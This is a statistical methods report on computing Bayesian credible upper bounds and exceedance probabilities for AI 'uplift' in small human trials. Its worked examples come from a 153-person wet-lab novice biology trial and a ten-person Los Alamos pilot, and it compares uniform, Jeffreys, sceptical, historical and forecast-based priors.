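# Bayesian credible bounds on uplift from small human trials of AI assistance

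## What an uplift trial measures, and why small trials leave wide uncertainty

Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. Much of the research on it concerns biology and cybersecurity, because AI developers and governments want to know whether a model lets people do dangerous things they could not otherwise do. Testing the model alone does not answer this. A large language model (LLM) can outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory work and still fail to help a beginner in the lab who asks poor questions or cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. In an uplift trial, researchers therefore give the AI system to some participants but not others and compare how well each group does the same task.

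Some of these trials take place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person trial on cybersecurity challenges. Trials in a physical laboratory ("wet-lab" trials) are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a wet lab. The largest public wet-lab trial had 153 novices and was run by Active Site, a research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026).

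### Two arms and one question

Active Site recruited adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two arms. The 76 people in the internet arm could use search engines, videos and online textbooks but no AI. The 77 people in the LLM arm could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

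Random assignment justifies the word "causes" in the definition of uplift. People who choose to use an AI tool may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix the tool's effect with the effects of those differences. Random assignment evens out such differences on average. Any remaining gap between the arms comes from the AI or from chance, and statistical analysis estimates how large the contribution of chance could be.

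The participants worked alone for eight weeks, from late June to late August, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production the core sequence, a harmless stand-in for the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

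A trial also needs an estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, which specifies the people, task, comparison and measure. Here it was the difference between the two arms in the proportion of participants who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues counted every participant, scoring the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Excluding those 25 would change the estimand to how much AI helps people who keep attending, although in this trial the estimate would barely change.

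Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data can usually find one that shows an effect. Active Site pre-registered the trial by filing its design and main outcome with an outside registry before participants started work. It registered the full analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. Participants knew whether they had an AI, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from, because couriers had mixed them first. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The team was still blind, so it could not have chosen the new mark to produce a particular result, but the change can affect how many participants count as successes.

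### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio is the LLM arm's success rate divided by the baseline rate in the internet arm. Here it is 0.79, so people with AI succeeded about four-fifths as often as people without. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided P value of 0.759.

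Suppose AI access made no difference, so that the same nine people would have finished in either arm and chance alone determined how they were split between the two. Four or more of them would then land in the LLM arm about three times in four, which is the P value of 0.759. The result is therefore consistent with chance. But with nine successes in all, the test reaches the customary 5% level only if at least eight of them fall in the LLM arm, a success rate almost eight times the baseline.

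The confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data tolerably well. The 95% describes the method. If Active Site ran the same trial over and over and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true risk ratio. It is not the probability that the truth lies between 0.24 and 2.62, although people constantly read it that way. (The figure 2.62 turns up a second time in the paper, as the upper end of an interval from a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks. The match is a coincidence.)

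Why is the interval so wide, with 153 people and up to 156 hours of work from each? A textbook approximation shows where the width comes from. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

where 4 and 5 are the successes in each arm and 77 and 76 the participants. To get a 95% interval, one multiplies and divides the risk ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6. That gives 0.22 to 2.83, close to the published interval, for which Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts.

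Nearly all of the 0.65 standard error of the log risk ratio comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 terms, which depend on the number of successes in each arm rather than the number of participants. With ten times as many participants but still only nine successes, the interval would be no narrower. If those participants had instead succeeded at the original rates, giving 40 and 50 successes, it would run from about 0.53 to 1.18. Success counts also explain why the trial's estimate for cell culture, which 95 of the 153 participants passed, is much more precise. The upper end of that interval is 1.7 times the lower end, compared with 11 times for the core sequence. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the core-sequence result. Two more successes in the LLM arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

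Hong and colleagues expected about 45 participants to complete the core sequence, but only nine did. They chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete it. At those rates, 75 people per arm would give 90% power, meaning a 90% probability of a statistically significant result if the true effect was as large as assumed. The assumed rates were far too high, mainly because most participants failed at molecular cloning and virus production. The planners had expected 58.5% of the internet arm to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. These shortfalls compounded because completing the sequence required passing every task in it.

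Outsiders were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a total of 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

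Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the baseline success rate they actually observed, 6.6%. The odds ratio compares the odds of success in the two arms, where the odds are the probability of succeeding divided by the probability of failing. The power was about 36% for a true odds ratio of 2 and about 73% for an odds ratio of 3. At this baseline, an odds ratio of 2 means a success rate of roughly 12% with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 means roughly 17%. So if AI access had nearly doubled the success rate, a trial like this one would have shown no significant difference nearly two times in three.

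### Newer evidence from the laboratory

A search up to December 2026 found no newer wet-lab uplift trials, but it did not cover the system cards that developers publish with their 2026 models, and one of those may include such a trial.

Some claims point the other way from the Active Site result. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. The institute also says that novices with an LLM could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks in its internal studies. Writing a protocol and carrying one out are different estimands, so the fivefold figure does not contradict the 0.79. The novices' success in the wet lab cannot show uplift without knowing how many succeed without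 an LLM.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts of the 2025 trial. They conclude that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is a reason to expect a different result from a repeat, but their analysis adds no successes to the nine in the 2025 trial. A repeat of the same size might not add many either. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after showing them the 2025 results, and the median forecast for the LLM arm's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, or about five and eight successes in an arm of 77 people.

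### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

The trial found no significant difference on the core sequence, but its confidence interval is too wide to rule out uplift. The interval contains 1, which is no effect, but also 0.5, which would mean that AI access halves people's chances, and 2, which would mean that it doubles them. Evidence of no effect would require an interval tight enough around 1 to exclude every effect that anyone would care about, say 0.9 to 1.1. There are also hints in the data that the effect was not zero. The LLM arm did somewhat better on four of the five single tasks, and the pooled Bayesian model puts the typical gain at about 1.4-fold, though that interval also spans 1.

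The trial is still useful because very large effects fit its data badly, and most of the forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. METR, an AI evaluation organisation where one of the trial's senior authors works, also values the trial's measurement of how much novices can do with the internet alone. This baseline had been a major point of disagreement, and knowing it will make uplift in any later trial easier to interpret.

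In an ordinary drug trial, a non-significant result keeps the drug off the market. In an uplift trial, a developer or regulator may take a non-significant result as a reason to leave safeguards as they are. In that case, the more harmful mistake is to miss a real effect. A 5% significance level doesn't guard against this mistake, because it only limits how often researchers report an effect that isn't there. The chance of missing a real effect depends on the trial's power, which here was poor for anything short of a very large effect. For safety, it is therefore more useful to ask how large the uplift could still be than whether the trial found any.

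A confidence interval shows only indirectly how likely a particular effect is, since it assigns no probabilities to effects. Bayesian statistics does assign them, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible effects before the data come in. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each possible effect. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over effects after the data.

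The nine successes alone show why the uncertainty is wide. If AI access made no difference, each success would be about equally likely to come from either arm. If it doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should come from the LLM arm. The likelihood of the observed split, four in the LLM arm and five in the internet arm, is then roughly as follows.

| True risk ratio | Probability that exactly four of nine successes fall in the LLM arm |
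|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 24% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The data are about 33 times as probable under no effect as under a fivefold effect, which is fairly strong evidence against a fivefold effect. They are only about two and a half times as probable under no effect as under a doubling, so they discriminate poorly between those two. Someone who considered only no effect and a doubling, and thought them equally likely before the trial, should afterwards put 71% on no effect and 29% on a doubling. Someone who had been 90% sure of a doubling should still be 79% sure of it. A real analysis spreads the prior over every possible risk ratio instead of two, but the calculation has the same form.

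## What a credible upper bound is and how to compute one

A credible upper bound states how large the uplift could still be. It is the value below which a stated share of the posterior lies. If θ is the uplift, on whatever measure, the one-sided 95% credible upper bound is the number U for which

P(θ ≤ U | data) = 0.95

where the vertical bar means "given". An analyst who accepts the prior and the statistical model should, after seeing the data, put 95% probability on an uplift of at most U and 5% on a larger one. U changes with the prior, the model, the measure of effect and the share, so nobody can interpret a bound that comes without them.

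### Computing a bound from nine successes

The simplest model of Active Site's core-sequence result gives each arm one unknown success rate and treats the participants as independent. The simplest prior is uniform, with every success rate from 0% to 100% equally probable before the trial. That is unrealistic for novices in a virology workflow, and other priors change the bound, but the uniform prior keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

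If the success rate in an arm is p, the likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. Multiplying by a uniform prior leaves that shape unchanged, and rescaling it gives the beta distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) gives the general rule that a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + s, β + f) posterior. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The LLM arm had 4 successes and 73 failures, so its posterior is Beta(5, 74). The internet arm had 5 successes and 71 failures, so its posterior is Beta(6, 72).

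These posteriors have means of 6.3% and 7.7%, slightly above the observed 5.2% and 6.6%, because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to each arm. This addition is small relative to 77 people but larger relative to four successes.

The posterior for uplift follows from these two distributions by simulation:

1. Draw one success rate from Beta(5, 74) and one from Beta(6, 72).
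2. Divide the first by the second to get a risk ratio, and subtract the second from the first to get a risk difference.
3. Repeat 100,000 times.
4. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest. The 95,000th is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Do the same with the differences.

This takes a few lines of code. The bound on the ratio typically varies between runs by about 0.01 with 100,000 draws and by about 0.1 with 1,000 draws.

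Hong and colleagues did not publish this analysis. The figures below are own arithmetic from their counts.

| Posterior quantity (own arithmetic, uniform priors) | Risk ratio | Risk difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.81 | −1.3 |
| Central 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.66 | −9.5 to 6.6 |
| One-sided 90% upper bound | 1.75 | 3.7 |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 2.19 | 5.2 |
| One-sided 97.5% upper bound | 2.66 | 6.6 |

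Under this model, there is a 95% probability that AI access multiplied the success rate by less than about 2.2, and a 36% probability that it raised the success rate at all. The standard-error formula from the previous section gives a similar bound. With 5, 79, 6 and 78 in place of 4, 77, 5 and 76, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.584. The ratio of the two posterior means is 0.823, and 0.823 × e^(1.645 × 0.584) is 2.15, close to the 2.19 in the table.

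### What people confuse with the bound

A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior above it and 2.5% below. Its top is therefore a one-sided 97.5% bound, and the one-sided 95% bound is always lower. Hong and colleagues' pooled model of all five tasks has a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, but they call 2.62 a "95% credible upper bound" when it is the 97.5% bound. If that posterior is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as the published figures suggest, its one-sided 95% bound is closer to 2.4. The error is on the cautious side, but it could mislead anyone comparing trials, because one team might report 2.2 and another 2.7 from identical data.

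Some software instead reports the highest posterior density (HPD) interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. The share of the posterior above its upper end isn't fixed. For the core sequence, the HPD interval ends at about 2.2 if the analyst works with the ratio and about 2.7 with its logarithm, although both describe the same posterior. Quantiles don't have this problem, because taking logarithms keeps the draws in the same order. Agresti and Min (2005), in *Frequentist Performance of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for Comparing Proportions*, recommend tail-based intervals for ratios for this reason. The choice can matter a good deal in very small trials. In one of Möller and Ahrenfeldt's examples, with no events among 20 people in one arm and two among 20 in the other, the tail-based interval ends at 2.47 and the HPD interval at 1.82.

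Hong and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the core sequence. It is almost the same as the credible interval in the table, but it describes repeated trials. Its upper limit means roughly that if the true ratio were 2.62 or more, at most 2.5% of such trials would give a result as low as the one Active Site got. A credible upper bound instead gives the probability that the true ratio is below it, given that result. The two intervals are close here because the uniform priors carry little information about the ratio compared with the data. They would differ more with a stronger prior.

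The upper bound of 2.19 is set so that the true ratio has a 5% probability of exceeding it. The posterior density stays above zero at every finite ratio, so the bound is not the largest possible effect. The bound also describes the average effect across the trial's participants, so a particular participant could have gained much more.

### The exceedance curve

The 95% in a bound is a convention. An analyst can avoid choosing a percentage by reporting the posterior probability that uplift is greater than each of a range of values. These are called exceedance probabilities, and plotting them against the values gives the exceedance curve. To compute each probability, the analyst finds the share of simulation draws above that value.

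| Risk ratio | Probability that the true ratio is higher (own arithmetic, uniform priors) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 2.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Every one-sided bound is a point on this curve. The 95% bound is where the curve falls to 5%, and the 90% bound is where it falls to 10%. Readers worried about a 1.5-fold uplift and those worried only about a fivefold one can both use the table to find the probability of the effect they care about, which the single figure of 2.19 does not give them.

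Two trials can also have the same upper bound but support quite different conclusions, because one may have found a doubling while the other found very little but was imprecise. If a much larger trial estimated the ratio to be very close to 2, with a one-sided 95% bound of 2.19, AI access would almost certainly have raised the success rate more than 1.5-fold. In the Active Site trial, which has the same bound, the probability of that is 15%.

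Drug regulators already use exceedance probabilities. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance Recap Podcast* on its 2026 draft guidance for Bayesian trials, the criterion for success is most often the posterior probability that the true effect exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the probability that the drug has any benefit. A drug company hopes this probability is high, whereas a developer checking whether its model is safe to release hopes the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold is low. How low it should be is a policy decision and can't be read off the curve.

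### No successes in the internet arm

On hard tasks, an arm of a trial may have no successes, which breaks the usual formulas. An arm of 76 people will have no successes only about 0.6% of the time if the true baseline success rate is 6.6%, but nearly half the time if it is 1%.

Suppose four of the 77 people in the LLM arm had succeeded and none of the 76 in the internet arm had. The observed risk ratio and the standard-error formula would then both involve dividing by zero, so neither could be computed. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the participants, doesn't help either because, as Möller and Ahrenfeldt point out, every resample of an arm with no events (here, successes) also has no events.

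Both posteriors still exist. The LLM arm's is Beta(5, 74), as before, and the internet arm's is Beta(1, 77), whose density is highest at a success rate of zero. We can draw from both as usual, but the posterior mean of the ratio is infinite, because baselines very close to zero have enough probability, and produce large enough ratios, to make the average grow without limit. A simulation will still print a finite mean, but that number is meaningless and jumps from run to run depending on the smallest baseline drawn. With one success in the internet arm, the mean is finite but the variance is still infinite. In the actual trial, with five successes in that arm, the mean of the ratio is 0.97 and the median is 0.81, so a few very large ratios already pull the mean up noticeably.

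Quantiles do not depend on how extreme the largest draws are, so they remain usable. By our own calculation, again with uniform priors, the median ratio in the hypothetical trial is 6.6, with a 97% probability that the ratio is above 1 and an 87% probability that it is above 2. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 95. That is too high to be reassuring, but it fairly reflects the data. AI probably helped, but the data put almost no upper limit on the ratio because the baseline could be a fraction of 1%. The risk difference is much less sensitive to this uncertainty, since changing the baseline from 0.1% to 0.01% barely affects it. Its median is 4.8 percentage points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 10 points.

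*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug side effects, gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at about 3/n if none of n people has the event. If all 76 people in a baseline arm fail, the limit on the baseline success rate is therefore about 3.9%. The rule follows from the probability of n failures in a row, which is (1 − p)^n for a success rate p. This is close to e^(−np), which is about 0.05 when np is 3. The exact limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for a 95% limit and 0.01 for a 99% limit, so the 99% limit for 76 people is 5.9%. The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% bound of 3.8%, nearly the same as the rule of three. These figures limit the success rate in one arm, and a bound on uplift also requires the LLM arm's results.

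Möller and Ahrenfeldt suggest inverting the ratio when the control group has no events. The estimate then becomes zero instead of infinity, but the 95-fold upper bound on uplift just becomes a lower bound of 1/95. Their comparison also shows that the choice of method matters a lot when counts are this small. In the example with no events in one arm of 20 and two in the other, the upper limit was 1.9 by one standard approximation for the odds ratio and 5.3 by an exact method. They warn against one Bayesian approach, a regression that puts the prior directly on the ratio, because it gave implausibly narrow intervals when the intervention arm had no events. They prefer the calculation with a separate prior for each arm.

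### How often such bounds hold

A frequentist will object that the 95% in a credible bound is only a degree of belief. The true uplift is a fixed number, and the prior may be wrong. A regulator who relies on many such bounds needs to know how often they turn out to be too low. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) treat coverage as the main property by which to judge a confidence interval. The definition of a 95% credible interval does not guarantee 95% coverage at every possible true value.

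The coverage of a 95% Bayesian interval can fall well below 95%. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) simulated estimates of a prevalence that depended on a second, unknown quantity. When the simulation fixed that quantity at the edge of the range its prior allowed, the intervals' coverage dropped to 71%.

Bayesians reply that nobody knows the true value, so coverage at a single chosen value is the wrong test. If the true values vary from trial to trial as the prior describes, a 95% credible upper bound holds in exactly 95% of trials, because 95% of the posterior probability lies below it for each possible dataset. In the same simulations, the Bayesian intervals had the right coverage when averaged this way and were shorter than the intervals built to cover at every value. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) found that the coverage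 of credible intervals depends on the sample size, the true rate and the distance between that rate and the centre of the prior, and noted that the coverage of frequentist intervals for proportions varies too.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it is reassuring only to the extent that the prior is realistic. Uniform priors imply a typical baseline of 50%. Coverage averaged over those priors offers little reassurance about trials with baselines of 7%, so it is worth checking coverage under conditions like those of an actual uplift trial.

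Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the usual textbook interval for a single success rate, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has erratic coverage. For small samples they recommend either the frequentist Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half a success and half a failure instead of the one of each that a uniform prior adds. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) found that the textbook interval for a risk difference could have coverage below 85% in small samples and that the Bayesian intervals clearly did better. Its data are paired, unlike those of an uplift trial, so the exact figures do not carry over.

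The Bayesian intervals lose their advantage when compared with better frequentist methods. Agresti and Min examined intervals for the difference, ratio and odds ratio in two-arm tables. They warn that the Bayesian intervals can have very poor coverage when the true effect is large, and recommend the Jeffreys prior to protect against this. With relatively small samples, they found that intervals from more informative priors, including the uniform, tended to do worse than confidence intervals derived from score tests. Hong and colleagues reported an interval of that kind for the core sequence.

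Even with a Jeffreys prior, credible intervals contain the true value too rarely when the sample is small enough. In the master's thesis *Exploring Bayesian credible intervals for common epidemiologic effect measures*, Shi (2020) simulated 30,000 tables of 20 people each and found this problem on all three measures studied. Shi got coverage close to 95% by using one prior for the lower end of the interval and a different one for the upper end.

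Most of this research concerns two-sided intervals, which can have good two-sided coverage but a bad upper bound. An interval can miss by lying entirely above or entirely below the true value, but the upper bound is wrong only when the interval lies below it. Shi describes earlier work by Lyles, Weiss and Waller on single success rates below 50%, in which the Jeffreys prior produced fewer intervals that were too high than the uniform prior did, but more that were too low. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) adds that one-sided intervals can be harder to construct well than two-sided ones because the distribution of an observed proportion is skewed.

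For a trial of Active Site's size, one can calculate how often the bound is too low by finding the bound for every possible pair of success counts and adding up the probabilities of the pairs whose bound falls below the true risk ratio. With a true baseline of 6.6% and a true ratio of 2, the one-sided 95% bound from uniform priors is too low in about 6% of trials. With a true ratio of 5, it is too low in about 7% (both figures are this report's own arithmetic, using approximate quantiles). The bound is therefore too low somewhat more often than the nominal 5%, and the error grows with the effect, as one would expect from Agresti and Min's warning. This happens because the uniform prior adds one success to each arm. The addition raises five successes in the internet arm by a fifth but 25 in the LLM arm by only a twenty-fifth, which pulls the ratio down.

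## How prior assumptions move the bound

The bounds in the previous section came from uniform priors. In the Active Site trial, other reasonable priors change the upper bound by at most a factor of two, but in a trial of ten people, the choice of prior can change it by a factor of eight.

### Six kinds of prior

The names for the types of prior are loosely defined. RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, reported that the drug industry group PhRMA asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to define the categories of prior in its 2026 draft guidance or cite literature that does.

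Uniform and Jeffreys priors on the success rate in each arm are meant to carry little information. The Jeffreys prior puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls such priors noninformative, but warns that a prior that looks neutral on one scale may imply something unintended on another. For example, if both success rates have uniform priors, the probability that the risk ratio exceeds any value r above 1 is 1/(2r). That gives a 25% chance that AI access at least doubles the success rate and a 2.5% chance that it multiplies it by 20 or more. Jeffreys priors give a 2.5% chance of a ratio above 260, because the success rate without AI is so often close to zero.

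A weakly informative prior makes only absurd values improbable. Hong and colleagues used priors of this type in their pooled model. The tables below use a normal prior on the logarithm of the ratio, centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 1.

A sceptical prior has the same centre but is much narrower. The one used here puts 95% of its probability on ratios between 0.5 and 2, which requires a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, on the log scale.

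A historical prior comes from earlier trials of the same intervention or from a large collection of loosely similar trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses 23,747 results from the Cochrane database of medical trial reviews. Dividing each result's estimate by its standard error gives a z-value, which is the true effect measured in standard errors plus random noise of known size. The spread of the z-values therefore reveals the spread of the true effects. The median trial had only about 13% power to detect its true effect, so a typical true effect was about 0.8 standard errors. A normal prior with that median absolute effect has a standard deviation of 1.2 standard errors. The published fits mix several normal distributions and have longer tails than this simplified prior.

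An elicited prior comes from people's stated beliefs. The one below uses the forecasts for the Active Site trial, which were 12% success in the internet arm and 27% in the LLM arm. It gives each forecast the weight of ten participants.

| Prior (own arithmetic) | Central 95% range of the risk ratio before any data | Probability of a ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each success rate | 0.05 to 20 | 25% |
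| Jeffreys on each success rate | 0.004 to 260 | 31% |
| Weakly informative | 0.14 to 7.1 | 24% |
| Sceptical | 0.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Historical, scaled to the Active Site trial | 0.22 to 4.6 | 19% |
| Elicited from forecasts | 0.36 to 48 | 60% |

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that shows how much these differences can matter. The pilot randomly split ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees into two groups of five. One group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other had only the internet. Both groups were allowed up to two attempts at the same three-day bacterial transformation task.

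On the first attempt, four of the five people in the internet arm and all five in the LLM arm passed the first day. One of the remaining four in the internet arm passed the second day, compared with three of five in the LLM arm. Everyone who reached the third day passed, so three of five people succeeded in the LLM arm and one of five in the internet arm, a risk ratio of 3.

The results after two attempts are less usable because the paper gives inconsistent counts for the internet arm. It says that one more person in that arm succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Its participant-by-participant table also shows three, one of whom failed the final confirmation test. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so even the first attempts don't cleanly measure what people could do alone.

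The standard-error formula for the log ratio gives

√(1/3 − 1/5 + 1/1 − 1/5) ≈ 0.97

With a flat prior on the log ratio, the estimated ratio is 3 and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 20. The sceptical prior lowers the estimate to 1.14 and the top of the interval to 2.2. When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is an average of their centres, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). The data have a precision of 1.07 and the sceptical prior a precision of 8.0, so the data get only 12% of the weight.

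A normal approximation is dubious with four successes in total, so the next table also gives results from exact binomial likelihoods. For the priors on the ratio, the exact calculation also needs a prior on the baseline. This prior is uniform over the baselines that keep both success rates below 100%. Another reasonable choice would lower the exact sceptical bounds by about 0.2.

| Prior for the Los Alamos pilot (own arithmetic) | One-sided 95% upper bound | Top of central 95% interval | Probability of a ratio above 2 |
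|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log ratio, normal approximation | 14.7 | 19.9 | 66% |
| Uniform on each success rate, exact | 9.4 | 13.7 | 53% |
| Jeffreys on each success rate, exact | 16.3 | 26.5 | 62% |
| Weakly informative, exact | 6.1 | 7.7 | 50% |
| Historical, normal approximation | 6.5 | 8.2 | 48% |
| Sceptical, normal approximation | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4% |
| Sceptical, exact | 2.1 | 2.3 | 6% |

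The exact calculation barely changes the result under the sceptical prior, but it shows that the two supposedly noninformative priors give quite different one-sided bounds, 9.4 and 16.3. The Jeffreys prior gives the higher bound because it makes very low baselines more probable, and with only one success in the internet arm, the data do little to rule them out.

Here the bound depends more on the prior than on the definition of success. One of the three people in the LLM arm who succeeded on the first attempt later failed the confirmation test. Counting that person as a failure lowers the one-sided bound under uniform priors from 9.4 to 7.2. Switching to the sceptical prior lowers it to 2.1.

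### Scepticism in a drug trial and in a risk assessment

In a drug trial, a sceptical prior protects patients because the company needs more evidence to establish that its drug has a large benefit. The FDA says that such priors have not been standard practice but may be appropriate when trials of closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to offer more than an incremental improvement.

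In an uplift trial, a large effect is the dangerous outcome. A skeptical prior therefore raises the amount of evidence needed to conclude that a model is dangerous, and it lowers the upper bound that a developer may cite as reassurance. An enthusiastic prior, the FDA's term for a prior with some positive belief in the effect, guards against the more serious mistake of underestimating the effect.

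There is still a serious argument for using a sceptical prior in a risk assessment:

1. Small trials often produce exaggerated estimates, so analysts should pull them towards no effect.
2. Very large effects are rare among interventions in general, and access to AI is an intervention like any other.
3. A prior should describe what people know before the trial. Caution about a dangerous outcome belongs in the decision rule, for instance in how low the probability of high uplift must be.

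The claim about exaggeration is well supported. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) examined 23,551 trials and concluded that statistically significant results tend to seriously overestimate the true effect. They also concluded that non-significant results often correspond to important effects, which is the more relevant warning after a null uplift trial. Exaggeration can't explain why the bound should fall in the Active Site trial, where the estimate was already below 1. The sceptical prior raises the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 0.95 but lowers the one-sided bound from 2.3 to 1.6. The bound falls because the prior adds information equivalent to 3.4 more trials of the same size that all found no effect.

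The claim that AI access is like other interventions is much weaker. Van Zwet (2022) points out that using the Cochrane results to interpret a particular trial means treating it as exchangeable with the others and ignoring everything that distinguishes it. There is little reason to treat a trial of chatbots in a laboratory as exchangeable with trials of medicines. More relevant evidence includes a fourfold gain in accuracy for novices on computer-based biology tasks and forecasts that success in the Active Site trial would more than double. This evidence makes a 2.5% prior probability of a doubling hard to defend, though it doesn't show that uplift in the lab is large.

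Historical priors also depend on an unbiased collection of studies. *Default informative priors for effect sizes*, a 2021 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, rejects one large set of published results because the set has a striking shortage of z-values between −2 and 2, a sign that null results went unpublished. Uplift research has a handful of wet-lab trials, too few to check for a similar shortage.

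The claim that caution belongs in the decision rule is right, in my view of the argument's logic, but it doesn't favour scepticism.

A prior that describes what people know has to rest on evidence, but this sceptical prior assumes the equivalent of three or four null trials that nobody has run. Van Zwet and Gelman, who favour shrinking noisy estimates, warn that shrinking them too much can lead researchers to miss real discoveries. In an uplift trial, that would mean missing a danger. A sceptical prior is therefore useful as one comparison among several, but a poor choice for the main analysis.

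A developer could object that, without a sceptical prior, a small trial can never reassure anyone. That is true for a trial of ten people, and the analysis should show it.

### The forecasts as a prior

The prior could instead be based on people's forecasts for the Active Site trial, which Parry and colleagues collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. METR describes such pre-registered predictions as a very useful reference point for interpreting a trial.

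The groups disagreed more about the success rates than about the ratio between them. The ratio for the full sample was 2.25. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 8% without AI and 16% with it, a ratio of 2. The virologists' were 30% and 40%, a ratio of 1.3. This was the closest of the three groups' ratios to the observed 0.79, although the virologists' success rates were the furthest from those observed.

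If the median forecasts had been exactly right, about nine people in the internet arm and 21 in the LLM arm would have completed the core sequence. Five did in the internet arm, and a shortfall at least that large would happen 9% of the time. Only four did in the LLM arm, which would happen about once in a million trials. The FDA calls this notable inconsistency between the data and the prior "prior-data conflict". Almost all of the conflict here came from the forecast for people with AI.

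How far the results should move the forecast depends on how much weight the forecast gets. The analyst has to choose that weight, because a median doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. If each forecast counts as much as ten participants, the priors are Beta(1.2, 8.8) for the internet arm and Beta(2.7, 7.3) for the LLM arm, and the posterior means are 7.2% and 7.7%. The forecast rate for the LLM arm was more than double the rate for the internet arm, but the posterior median ratio is only 1.07. If each forecast counts as much as 50 participants, the median ratio is still 1.6. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio is 2.7 with the ten-participant weight and 3.0 with the 50-participant weight, both higher than the 2.19 from uniform priors.

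Hong and colleagues cite research showing that, in social science, forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, which is a reason to discount the forecasts. A mixture prior can do this by combining an informative prior with a vague one and letting the data shift the weight between them. For the LLM arm, the four observed successes are 33 times as probable under a uniform prior as under the 50-participant forecast. If the forecast starts with 80% of the weight and the uniform prior with 20%, the forecast's weight falls to 11%.

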